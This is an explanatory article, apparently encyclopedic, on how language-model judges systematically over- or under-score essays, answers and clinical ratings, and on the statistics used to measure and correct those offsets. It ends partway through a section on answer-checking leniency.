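# Directional Bias in Language Model Scoring: How Systematic Over- and Under-Rating Is Measured, Explained and Corrected

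## What does it mean for a model's scores to lean in one direction?

Directional bias in language model scoring is a model's tendency to err more in one direction than the other when it grades or rates something. For example, it might mark essays too low or rate an illness as worse than it is. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its developer has usually trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People now use LLMs for work that once needed a human assessor, such as marking essays, checking another model's answers or estimating from an interview how depressed someone is. Any assessor makes mistakes, which largely cancel in an average if they fall evenly on both sides. But when they fall mostly on one side, averaging more scores doesn't remove the bias, and it can move a whole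 group of people across a pass mark or a threshold for treatment.

A model used for scoring is called an LLM judge. The term first referred to models that evaluate other models' output, and many researchers still use it only in that sense. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) applies it to any model that assesses human or machine-made material against a rubric, and lists proposed uses in peer review, student grading, content moderation, hiring and social-science annotation. The broader sense is more useful because scores can lean in any of these settings.

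*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines a judge as a function that takes one or more items and an evaluation context and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. The context normally includes a rubric (the written criteria) and a scale. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, the judge receives a legal task, a reference solution and the solution to be marked. It awards points on several dimensions, and the total out of 100 converts to the 0–18 grades of German law schools. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had models read 189 interviews and rate the eight symptoms of the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire. Its total runs from 0 to 24, and 10 or more counts as a positive screen. Some scales have only two values. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked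 models whether a software agent operating a computer had completed its task, yes or no.

### Signed error and its sign

Measuring a lean takes a second score for the same item, from a human or from some accepted criterion. This is the reference score. The signed error is then

signed error = judge's score − reference score

with the plus or minus kept. Its mean over a set of items is the offset. An offset of +0.5 on a five-point scale means that the judge scores half a point above the reference on average.

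The meaning of a positive signed error depends on the scale. On a quality scale, a positive error means the judge is lenient, and a negative error means it is harsh. On a scale of severity, urgency or risk, a positive error means the judge over-rates the problem. The sign is easy to misread when the scale counts faults. The judge in *CliniCIRCA* (2026) looked for errors in summaries of mental health records and reported, on average, 4.3 more per summary than a human annotator confirmed. Its signed error is positive, but it was harsh on the summaries' quality, because a higher count means a worse summary.

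Studies differ in which score they subtract from the other, so anyone comparing them has to check the order of subtraction before interpreting the sign. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, subtracts the human score from the judge's, as above. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) subtracts the judge's score from the human one, so a positive value means the judge scored lower. Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses both directions in one table of essay graders. The table gives the leniency of Llama 3.3 70B as −0.38 on the statistical model's scale, where positive means harsh, and as +30 in raw points, where positive means lenient.

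Directional bias, which concerns whether a judge's scores fall above or below the reference, is separate from two better-known faults of LLM judges. As *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) explains, a judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears, and one with length (or verbosity) bias favours the longer answer even when the shorter is better. Both faults concern the features that lead a judge to give a good score.

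### Three judges with three kinds of error

Suppose a teacher has marked five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and three judges mark them again. Judge A adds a point to every mark and would have to give the last essay a 6, so Judges A and B get only the first four.

| | Essay worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 | Worth 4 | Worth 5 | Offset | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
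| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | – | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Judge C | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Judge A has a pure offset. Subtract 1 from every mark and the judge is perfect.

Judge B is wrong by as much as Judge A on every essay, so its mean absolute error, which ignores signs, is the same. But B's errors alternate between too high and too low, so its offset is zero. B is unreliable but does not lean in one direction, so no single correction helps. Grok 4.3 came close to this pattern in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026). It scored some answers well above the human expert and others well below, and its net error was small.

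Judge C is the awkward one. Its offset is zero and its correlation with the teacher is perfect, and still it flatters the weakest essay by a full point and robs the strongest of one. This is range compression: scores drawn towards the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which looks for the pattern in clinical scoring, uses the older name, central tendency. Judge C follows the rule

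score = 1.5 + 0.5 × reference

so its signed error is 0.5 × (3 − reference). That is positive below 3, negative above 3, and larger the further an essay lies from the middle.

C's offset therefore depends on which essays it scores. The offset is +0.6 for five essays worth 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, but −0.6 for five worth 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Two researchers using the same model and prompt could correctly report opposite results, one finding the judge lenient and the other finding it harsh. Because an offset describes a judge together with a particular set of items, it can mislead when quoted without them.

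### Why correlation and AUC miss an offset

Judges A and C both have a correlation of 1 with the teacher. Pearson's correlation subtracts each rater's mean from that rater's scores, so a point added to every mark cancels out. It then divides by each rater's spread, which cancels C's halving of the distances. Spearman's correlation replaces scores with ranks, so any change that preserves their order has no effect on the coefficient. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, altered a real set of ratings so that one rater overestimated the low values and underestimated the high ones. Spearman's coefficient was 0.94, compared with 0.93 for the unaltered data.

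Medical studies often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It needs a reference that splits people into two groups, such as those who screen positive for depression and those who do not. The AUC is the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who screens positive than to a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on how the judge's scores compare with each other, so adding a constant, such as six points, to every patient's total would leave it unchanged, as long as the scale had room for the higher totals.

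Rank statistics can still be valid when a judge's scores lean in one direction. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares a judge with a steady offset to a very strict teacher, who marks everyone down but may still put them in the right order. If the order is right, the scores can be used as they stand to pick the best of nine models, but not to decide whether a model has reached a pass mark.

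Measures of agreement do better, but they don't show which way a judge leans. Percent agreement is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. If they agree on 90 answers out of 100, agreement is 90% however the other ten split. When the judge wrongly passes five of those and wrongly fails five, its pass rate is exactly right; when it wrongly passes all ten, its pass rate is 10 points too high. Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for matches expected by chance, and its quadratically weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. An offset lowers the weighted form, as Sunkavalli notes, but the resulting number gives neither the size of the offset nor its direction. When *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) pooled the evidence on medical uses, the three widely reported measures it could compare were agreement rate, kappa and correlation,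 none of which shows the direction of an offset. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the offset alongside agreement, because high agreement can hide differences in scores.

### What an offset does near a cut-off

Many scores are used to make a decision, such as whether to pass or refer someone. Suppose a judge adds 3 points to every PHQ-8 total, and the cut-off is the usual 10. The decision changes only for people whose own questionnaires total 7, 8 or 9. Someone with a 4 gets a 7, which is still below the cut-off, and someone with a 15 gets an 18 but would have screened positive anyway. The resulting decisions are the same as those from applying a cut-off of 7 to the original questionnaire totals.

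Lin compares a rater that leans in one direction to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero. The harm depends on the size of the offset and on how many people score just below the cutoff, which can be a lot in a screening population. Among Lin's raters, each extra point of over-rating around the middle of the range flagged about 13 more people in every 100. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had nearly the same AUC in their typical set-ups (0.81 and 0.80), but out of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on their own questionnaires, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral would flag 80.

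Statisticians knew about this problem well before language models. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two formulas that British researchers tested for predicting heart disease within ten years. The second had a very slightly higher AUC (0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated risk. At the same 20% risk threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the first would select 110.

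Range compression can also change who passes, but the direction of the change depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, Judge C passes and fails the same essays as the teacher. With a pass mark of 4, C fails the essay worth 4 because it gives that essay 3.5, and with a pass mark of 2, it passes the essay worth 1.

### Yes/no verdicts: sensitivity and specificity

A judge that answers only yes or no can still lean, and two proportions describe how. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the judge marks positive. Specificity, as defined in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, is the share of truly negative items that the judge marks negative. If "positive" means "this answer is good", a lenient judge has low specificity because it accepts bad answers, and a harsh judge has low sensitivity because it rejects good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge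 Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that calls everything correct. Its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and it reports a pass rate of 100% for any model.

If "positive" means "ill" or "harmful", low specificity means many false alarms. By Lin's figures, in a group of 100 people with 30 positive screens, Qwen2.5 7B would miss 14 of the 30, a sensitivity of 53%, and correctly clear 62 of the other 70, a specificity of 89%. Mistral 7B would miss only one, a sensitivity of 97%, but clear only 19, a specificity of 27%. Qwen2.5 7B would therefore get more decisions right, 78 against 48, while Mistral 7B would catch 13 more positive screens but raise 43 more false alarms. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless referral.

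High overall accuracy can conceal very low specificity. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on pupils' faulty computer programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity). Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Given 1,000 pieces of feedback, 925 of them valid, a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would accept 888 of the valid pieces and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones. About 91% of its verdicts would be right, but it would miss three quarters of the invalid feedback it was meant to catch.

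Scoring a yes as 1 and a no as 0 brings these verdicts back to signed error. A false pass is an error of +1 and a false fail is −1, so the offset is

(share of bad items × (1 − specificity)) − (share of good items × (1 − sensitivity))

This rearranges a result that Lee and colleagues derive. In their example, the judge has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. If a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, this judge wrongly passes 15, wrongly fails 5, and reports a pass rate of 60%. If a model gets 90 right, the judge wrongly passes 3, wrongly fails 9, and reports 84%. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the model's true accuracy is 75%. As with Judge C's marks, the weak model looks better than it is, the strong one looks worse, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

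### Too high compared with what?

Each of these quantities is a difference from a reference score, which is usually somebody's judgement. If one teacher gives an essay a 3 and another gives it a 4, a judge model that gives it 3.5 is lenient compared with the first teacher and harsh compared with the second. The same problem arises in psychiatry. Lin describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews.

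Reference scores are sometimes deliberately strict or lenient. The annotators for *OSReward* counted an answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the computer, even if it was correct. A judge that accepted such an answer would be lenient by that rule but accurate by a looser one. Range compression also depends on the reference. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, people rated social bias higher than the judge did where the judge's score was low and slightly lower where it was high, so the human scores were the compressed ones. Random error in the reference can also make a judge seem to compress the scale when it does not, an artefact known as regression to the mean.

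Some comparisons between models hold even when the reference scores are doubtful. Sunkavalli's main human scores came from essay-correction websites, with no record of who had marked what, so the paper treats them as a zero point for the scale and not as the truth. When the average of the judges was used as the zero point instead, the 12 models kept the same order from lenient to harsh, and the gap between the two extremes was still 219 points out of 1,000. Changing the zero point affects only the claim that a given model is harsher than people are. That claim is meaningful only if it specifies which people, questionnaire or rule the model is being compared with.

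## How is the lean measured against human raters?

To measure a judge's lean, researchers first settle on a rubric and a group of human raters. They then choose items from across the whole scale, have at least two people rate each item independently, and score the same items with the judge. For each item, they subtract the human score from the judge's score.

The items have to span the scale because a judge's error can change sign between the low and high ends, as Judge C's did. In a random sample, very poor and very good work may be too rare to reveal this. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* therefore used 100 clock drawings from each of the top five score levels and all 97 available from the lowest.

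The second human rating shows how much the reference score depends on who gave it, so neither rater should see the other's scores or the judge's. The average of the two ratings can serve as the reference for the offset, but some later checks need the individual ratings. The judge should run with the same prompt, settings and model version as in actual use.

Comparing the scores in pairs removes the differences between items, which are usually much larger than the offset. If the human's marks and the judge's marks each have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and correlate at 0.65, the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 1.0. If the human marked one batch of essays and the judge another, each batch would need nearly three times as many essays to give the same precision.

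### The offset and its margin of error

Suppose that over 100 essays the judge's marks are on average 0.3 points above the human marks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the offset is 1.0 ÷ √100 = 0.1, so the 95% confidence interval is

0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or 0.10 to 0.50

The judge is very probably lenient, but by anything from a tenth of a point to half a point.

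The same arithmetic gives the sample size for a planned study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an offset d at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

items, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. For an offset of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, that is 14² = 196. Halving the offset to 0.1 raises the number to 784. Large offsets are cheap to find. Sunkavalli used a paired test to look for shifts between model versions, and 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The smallest, 19 points on a 1,000-point scale, took about 100.

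In these formulas, n is the number of items. Scoring 100 essays three times each still gives a sample of 100, because the three scores for an essay share whatever the judge gets wrong about it. For the same reason, Sunkavalli calculated intervals by resampling whole essays.

### Limits of agreement

A judge can make large errors on individual essays even when the interval around its offset is narrow. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) proposed limits of agreement to describe errors on single cases. These limits are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of differences fall between them if the differences are roughly normally distributed. For the judge above, the limits are −1.66 and 2.26. It scores essays 0.3 points too high on average, but it may score one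 essay more than 1.5 points too low and another more than 2 points too high.

Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings from 17 people correlated at 0.94 and differed on average by only 2.1 litres per minute, but the limits of agreement ran from about −80 to +76, far too wide for clinical use. Two oxygen monitors in another example had a small but statistically significant offset of 0.42 percentage points. Their limits were −2.0 and 2.8, and Bland and Altman judged them close enough for one to replace the other. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on what the scores are for, and Bland and Altman advise deciding this before collecting the data.

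A Bland–Altman plot shows each item as a point, with the difference between the two scores on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis. Horizontal lines mark the mean difference and the two limits. If the cloud of points is level but sits above zero, the judge has a steady positive offset. A sloping cloud suggests the lean changes along the scale, and a widening cloud means the differences become more scattered. On a five-point scale many points overlap, so a table is often easier to read.

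### Errors at each score level

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often each human score is paired with each judge score. In this invented example, a teacher and a judge each grade 100 answers from 1 (weak) to 3 (good).

| | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 1 (30 answers) | 12 | 16 | 2 | +0.67 |
| Teacher gives 2 (40 answers) | 3 | 27 | 10 | +0.18 |
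| Teacher gives 3 (30 answers) | 0 | 9 | 21 | −0.30 |

The judge and the human raters agree on 60 answers. Of the other 40, the judge grades 28 higher than the human raters do and 12 lower. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The judge's offset from the human grades is +0.18.

The last column shows that this leniency comes mostly from the weak answers. In a class with 10% weak, 30% adequate and 60% good answers, the same errors at each level would produce an offset of −0.06. A study that samples evenly across the scale has to reweight its results to match the mix of answers that the judge will actually mark.

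The slope of the judge's scores on the human scores summarizes the pattern in one number. Here the judge's average grade rises by about 0.52 for each extra point from the teacher. A slope of 1 would mean the signed error is the same at every level, and a slope below 1 looks like range compression. In the clock-drawing study, 92% of GPT-5's scores were within a point of the human score, but it gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5.

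### Regression to the mean

A slope below 1 can also come from random error in the human scores. Let T be the average score that an item would get from many human raters, and let H be one rater's score, which equals T plus random error. The reliability of the human score, r, is the share of the variance in H that comes from real differences in T. An item with a very high H is probably good, but it probably also got a generous reading. If T rises with H in a straight line, the expected value of T for items with a given H is

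mean + r × (H − mean)

A judge with no lean gives T on average, perhaps with random noise of its own. Its expected signed error at human score H is therefore

mean + r × (H − mean) − H = (r − 1) × (H − mean)

If the human scores have a reliability of 0.7, an item that the human scored 10 points above the mean appears under-rated by 3 points, and one 10 points below appears over-rated by 3. The slope of the judge's scores on the human scores is 0.7, even though the judge does not compress the scale. The judge would look harsh in a study that checked only the essays with the highest human marks. Using the average of two human ratings as the reference raises the reliability to about 0.82 and reduces the apparent error from 3 points to 1.8.

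Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, used 200 pairs of finger and arm blood pressure readings to show how badly it can mislead to plot the difference between two methods against one of them. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading. The first correlation suggests that the finger method reads relatively low at high pressures, and the second suggests the opposite. The difference had a correlation of 0.17 with the average of the two readings, a weak sign that it rises with pressure.

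This is why their plot has the average on its horizontal axis. The plot can still show a false slope if one method has much more random error than the other, as may happen when comparing a single hurried human rating with the score from a model that gives nearly the same score every time.

A better check uses two independent human ratings of each item. The researcher groups the items by the first rater's score and measures the judge's error against the second rater's. If the first rater scored a group of essays 10 points above the mean and the reliability is 0.7, the second rater scores them 7 points above the mean on average. A judge with no lean does the same, so the false error disappears.

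Real compression still shows up in the check, although it looks smaller than it is. A judge that halves every distance from the mean would score those essays 3.5 points above the mean, which is 6.5 points below the first rater's score and 3.5 below the second's. At a true score 10 points above the mean, the judge's actual error is −5, so the naive comparison with the first rater exaggerates the compression and the corrected comparison with the second understates it. Dividing the judge's 3.5 points above the mean by the second rater's 7 recovers the true slope of 0.5.

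The check changed some of Sunkavalli's conclusions. The judges seemed to compress the scale strongly on the audit's Brazilian essays, but each essay had only one human score, so Sunkavalli treats the size of the effect as an upper bound. For four sets of English essays with two trained raters, the compression held up in two sets, was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth.

*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, 2020) shows that the quality of the human ratings also strongly affects the usual performance figures, so systems tested against ratings of different quality cannot be compared. The paper proposes PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean squared error), which measures how well a system predicts the human raters' true scores instead of one rater's noisy ones. Because PRMSE squares the errors, it does not give their direction.

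### What kappa and the intraclass correlation register

Essay-scoring studies usually report quadratically weighted kappa. Expanding its definition shows exactly where an offset enters:

kappa = 2 × covariance ÷ (judge's variance + human variance + offset²)

Squaring removes the sign of an offset and makes a small one hard to detect. Suppose the judge's and the human's scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.7. With no offset, kappa is 0.70. An offset of 0.3 lowers it only to 0.67, an offset of 0.5 to 0.62, and an offset of 1 to 0.47. A kappa of 0.62 could equally come from a judge with no offset whose scores have about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the human's.

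Kappa also depends on which items are in the sample. If the judge with the 0.3 offset marked a class with half the variance in true quality, the same errors would lower its kappa from 0.67 to 0.50. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that kappa can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the balance of scores and the score range. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, report kappa together with the direction of the errors and how stable the estimates of that direction are.

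The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) starts from a model of each score as an overall mean plus an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a leftover error. In its absolute-agreement form it estimates

item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

In the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a judge's offset from the human rater adds to the rater variance and lowers the coefficient, whether the judge rates higher or lower than the human. The consistency form leaves out rater variance, so an offset does not affect it.

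Models can agree closely with each other while differing from people, so it also matters whose agreement the coefficient describes. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average score of each panel was highly reliable on every scale. The two panels agreed less well with each other, though their agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale.

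### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Simple subtraction works when every rater scores every item. In large examinations each person marks only some of the scripts, so a low average may mean a harsh marker or a weak batch. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two, provided that the batches overlap. As Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it, the model is

log(P(k) ÷ P(k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

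P(k) is the probability that rater j gives item n the score k on criterion i, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next score down. The four terms on the right are:

- θₙ, the level of the quality being measured in item n, such as how good an essay is
- δᵢ, the difficulty of criterion i, which is higher if high scores on it are harder to get
- αⱼ, the rater's harshness, which specialists call severity
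- τₖ, the threshold between score k − 1 and score k

All four are in logits, or units of log-odds. Suppose an essay is equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 from an average rater. For a rater one logit harsher, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall from 1 to 0.37, so when this rater gives a 3 or a 4, it is a 4 only 27% of the time.

A harshness estimate needs a zero point, and studies set it differently. Sunkavalli fixed it at the human score, so each judge's value is its distance from that score. Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the model to hate-speech ratings by 11,143 people, then held the values for comments and survey questions fixed while estimating α for nine LLMs. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate models to eight human raters and 17 LLM judges. Each fit has its own zero, so the two sets of harshness values do not show whether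 the judges as a group were harsher than the people.

The sign also needs checking. On a scale of hatefulness, a rater with a high α is less likely to call a comment hateful. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a larger "severity" value means a more lenient rater, and the LLM had the largest value.

The basic model assumes that a rater is equally harsh on every question. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this by adding a term for each judge-question pair, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The language models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their average harshness predicted, and generally reported dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide less readily. Range compression, where a rater avoids the extremes of the scale, also breaks the assumption of constant harshness. Giving each rater separate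 thresholds can capture this, because such a rater's thresholds lie further apart.

Residuals, the differences between actual scores and those the model expects, show where else the model fits badly. Cong and colleagues found that large residuals were most common on factual consistency for the LLM judges and on coherence for the human raters. In Sunkavalli's data, an essay's scores on different criteria were too interdependent for the model's assumptions to hold. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only descriptively and checked its results against plain averages, which ranked the judges in the same order.

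### Generalizability theory and repeated calls

Researchers use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Several raters must score the same items, and they must do so more than once if the researcher wants to separate chance variation from the rest. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 essays three times each.

| Source of variation | What it means | Share of variance |
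|---|---|---|
| Essay and its topic | Some essays get higher scores from all judges | 60.2% |
| Judge | Some judges score higher on all essays | 16.7% |
| Judge combined with essay or topic | A judge favours or marks down particular work | 15.3% |
| Repetition | The same judge scores the same essay differently on another call | 7.8% |

The score from each call is the sum of the true score, the judge's offset, its particular error on that essay, and random noise. Averaging k calls to the same judge divides the variance of the noise by k but leaves the offset and the particular error unchanged. By Sunkavalli's figures, a single call to a randomly chosen judge typically differs by 98 points, on the 1,000-point scale, from the average score the judges would give that essay. Averaging ten calls reduces the difference to 89, and no number of calls would bring it below 88.

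Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, has a similarly limited effect. At temperature 0 the judges' scores varied less from call to call, but their average harshness moved by no more than 9 points. Averaging repeated calls can even make a judge look better than it will be in use. Bland and Altman (1986) point out that averaging repeated measurements leaves the estimated bias unchanged but makes the differences look less scattered. If the judge will score each essay only once, limits of agreement calculated from averaged calls are too narrow.

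The most common summary in generalizability theory, the generalizability coefficient, measures how consistently raters rank people, so it leaves out differences in average harshness. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two human and seven AI raters on 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the AI raters. On the email tasks, the estimated variance in harshness among the AI raters was zero, but the human raters tended to give higher scores overall. A lean that all the AI raters share doesn't add to the variance between them, so it can only be detected by comparing their scores with human scores.

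### How far apart are two trained people?

Human raters also have offsets from each other, and these give a benchmark for the judge's offset. The same paired analysis, run on the two human ratings, gives the gap between their averages and the scatter around it. On Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays, the averages of the two trained raters differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, although the raters still disagreed about individual essays. On the first set, marked from 1 to 6, the typical difference between them was 0.63 points, but their averages were less than 0.04 points apart because their disagreements almost cancelled out, as Judge B's did.

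Other pairs of raters differ more. The variances that Song and colleagues report imply that their two experienced examiners' average scores differed by roughly 0.4 points on a scale of 0 to 6, or about 7% of the range. A judge with an offset of 3% would differ from its reference by at least three times as much as Sunkavalli's raters differed from each other, but by less than half as much as these two examiners did.

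## Do models rate the quality of writing and answers too high or too low?

Both errors are common, and the direction depends heavily on the task. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, nearly every model gave lower scores than people did, and the gap was far larger than the differences between trained raters. Models that check answers or review scientific papers more often score too high. On clinical texts, a single model can overrate a summary's accuracy and underrate its thoroughness.

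### Essays

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models from four developers marked 977 practice essays written in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public dataset from an essay-scoring competition, but Sunkavalli lost access to the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, between the two rounds. An ENEM essay gets 0 to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a total out of 1,000.

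The table gives each judge's offset as a percentage of the score range, so 1% on the Portuguese essays is 10 points.

| Judge | Offset, Portuguese essays | Correlation with human scores, Portuguese essays | Offset, English essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0% | 0.50 | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3% | 0.50 | −11.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.0% | 0.53 | −21.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5% | 0.49 | −16.0% |
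| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6% | 0.51 | −21.7% |
| Nova Pro | −6.3% | 0.51 | −16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −10.1% | 0.51 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.7% | 0.55 | −17.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7% | 0.52 | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7% | 0.56 | −17.8% |
| Nova Lite | −14.8% | 0.47 | −21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9% | 0.53 | −18.4% |

On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores, while all the other judges scored them 23 to 189 points below. The correlations don't show these differences. They all lie between 0.47 and 0.56, and the harshest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a slightly higher correlation than Llama 3.3.

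The Portuguese reference scores come from essay-correction websites, whose markers may have been generous. The English reference is more reliable because it combines two trained raters whose averages differed by only about 1% of the range. On average, all 11 judges scored each of the four sets of essays below this reference. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest, scoring the first set too low by 42% of the range, or about two points on a scale from 1 to 6.

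Sunkavalli also reworded the rubrics. This hardly changed the order of the judges from lenient to harsh in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89), but changed it considerably in English (0.56). The English essays are therefore good evidence that these models mark harshly, but weak evidence about which model is harshest.

Harshness also varied with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below, though regression to the mean inflates both figures. All 11 judges also compressed the gap between weak and strong essays on the two English sets where this effect remained after a check with a second rater. The pattern reversed on a set of long narrative essays, where the typical judge was harsher on the weaker work. Adding the same number of points to every essay to correct for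 harshness would therefore leave the weak essays too high on the two compressed sets and too low on the narrative one.

Replacing a judge with a newer version can move the marks as much as switching to a different developer's model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
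| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to plausibly be due to chance, and even the two Claude Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between years, its average score would fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if its pupils wrote just as well as before. Kappa clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that it would stay the same and the shifts would therefore go unnoticed.

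In another pre-registered test, Sunkavalli checked whether harshness distorts the choice of a judge. An offset lowers kappa, so a harsh judge could rank below a lenient one that is worse at ordering essays. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on half of the essays, subtracted them from its marks on the other half, and compared the kappa rankings before and after. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale, and chance could produce reversals of up to about 0.107. This null result is weak, because the test could have missed a reversal half as large as the gap between the worst judge's kappa (0.18) and the best's (0.38).

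The audit also covered halo, a rater's tendency to let a general impression affect the marks on separate criteria. Sunkavalli compared models and trained raters on the same essays and found no good evidence that the models showed more of it. Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

Finally, Sunkavalli tested how much a small calibration set helps. Before correction, the judges' root-mean-square error on new Portuguese essays averaged 191 points. Subtracting each judge's offset, estimated from 10 essays with human scores, reduced the error to 167 points. Using 100 essays reduced it to 160. A straight-line correction, which also adjusts the spread of the marks, reduced it to 154, but this further improvement could be due to chance. Most of the remaining error was disagreement with the human scores about particular essays, which subtracting a constant cannot remove.

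The effect on pass and fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human score but failed on Nova Lite's. Correcting for Nova Lite's offset, estimated from 100 essays, cut these wrongful fails to 10%. The correction also raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, because it lifts weak essays along with strong ones. Wrong decisions fell overall from 57% to 26%, which is still far too high to use Nova Lite as the only judge.

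Trained people do much better than uncorrected model judges. On the first English set, Sunkavalli took the second human rater's marks as the reference and set the pass mark at 4 out of 6. The model judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays, with a median of 66%, while the first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

### Answers and feedback

When models check whether an answer is right, researchers have more often found them lenient than harsh. Thakur and colleagues reported leniency in 2024 on an easy task, marking answers to 400 trivia questions with the accepted answers provided. Human markers agreed with their majority verdict more than 98% of the time. Thakur and colleagues measured leniency by assuming that a judge either reaches the right verdict or guesses, and estimating how often it would guess that an answer is correct. An unbiased judge would do so half the time. The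 estimate was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B.

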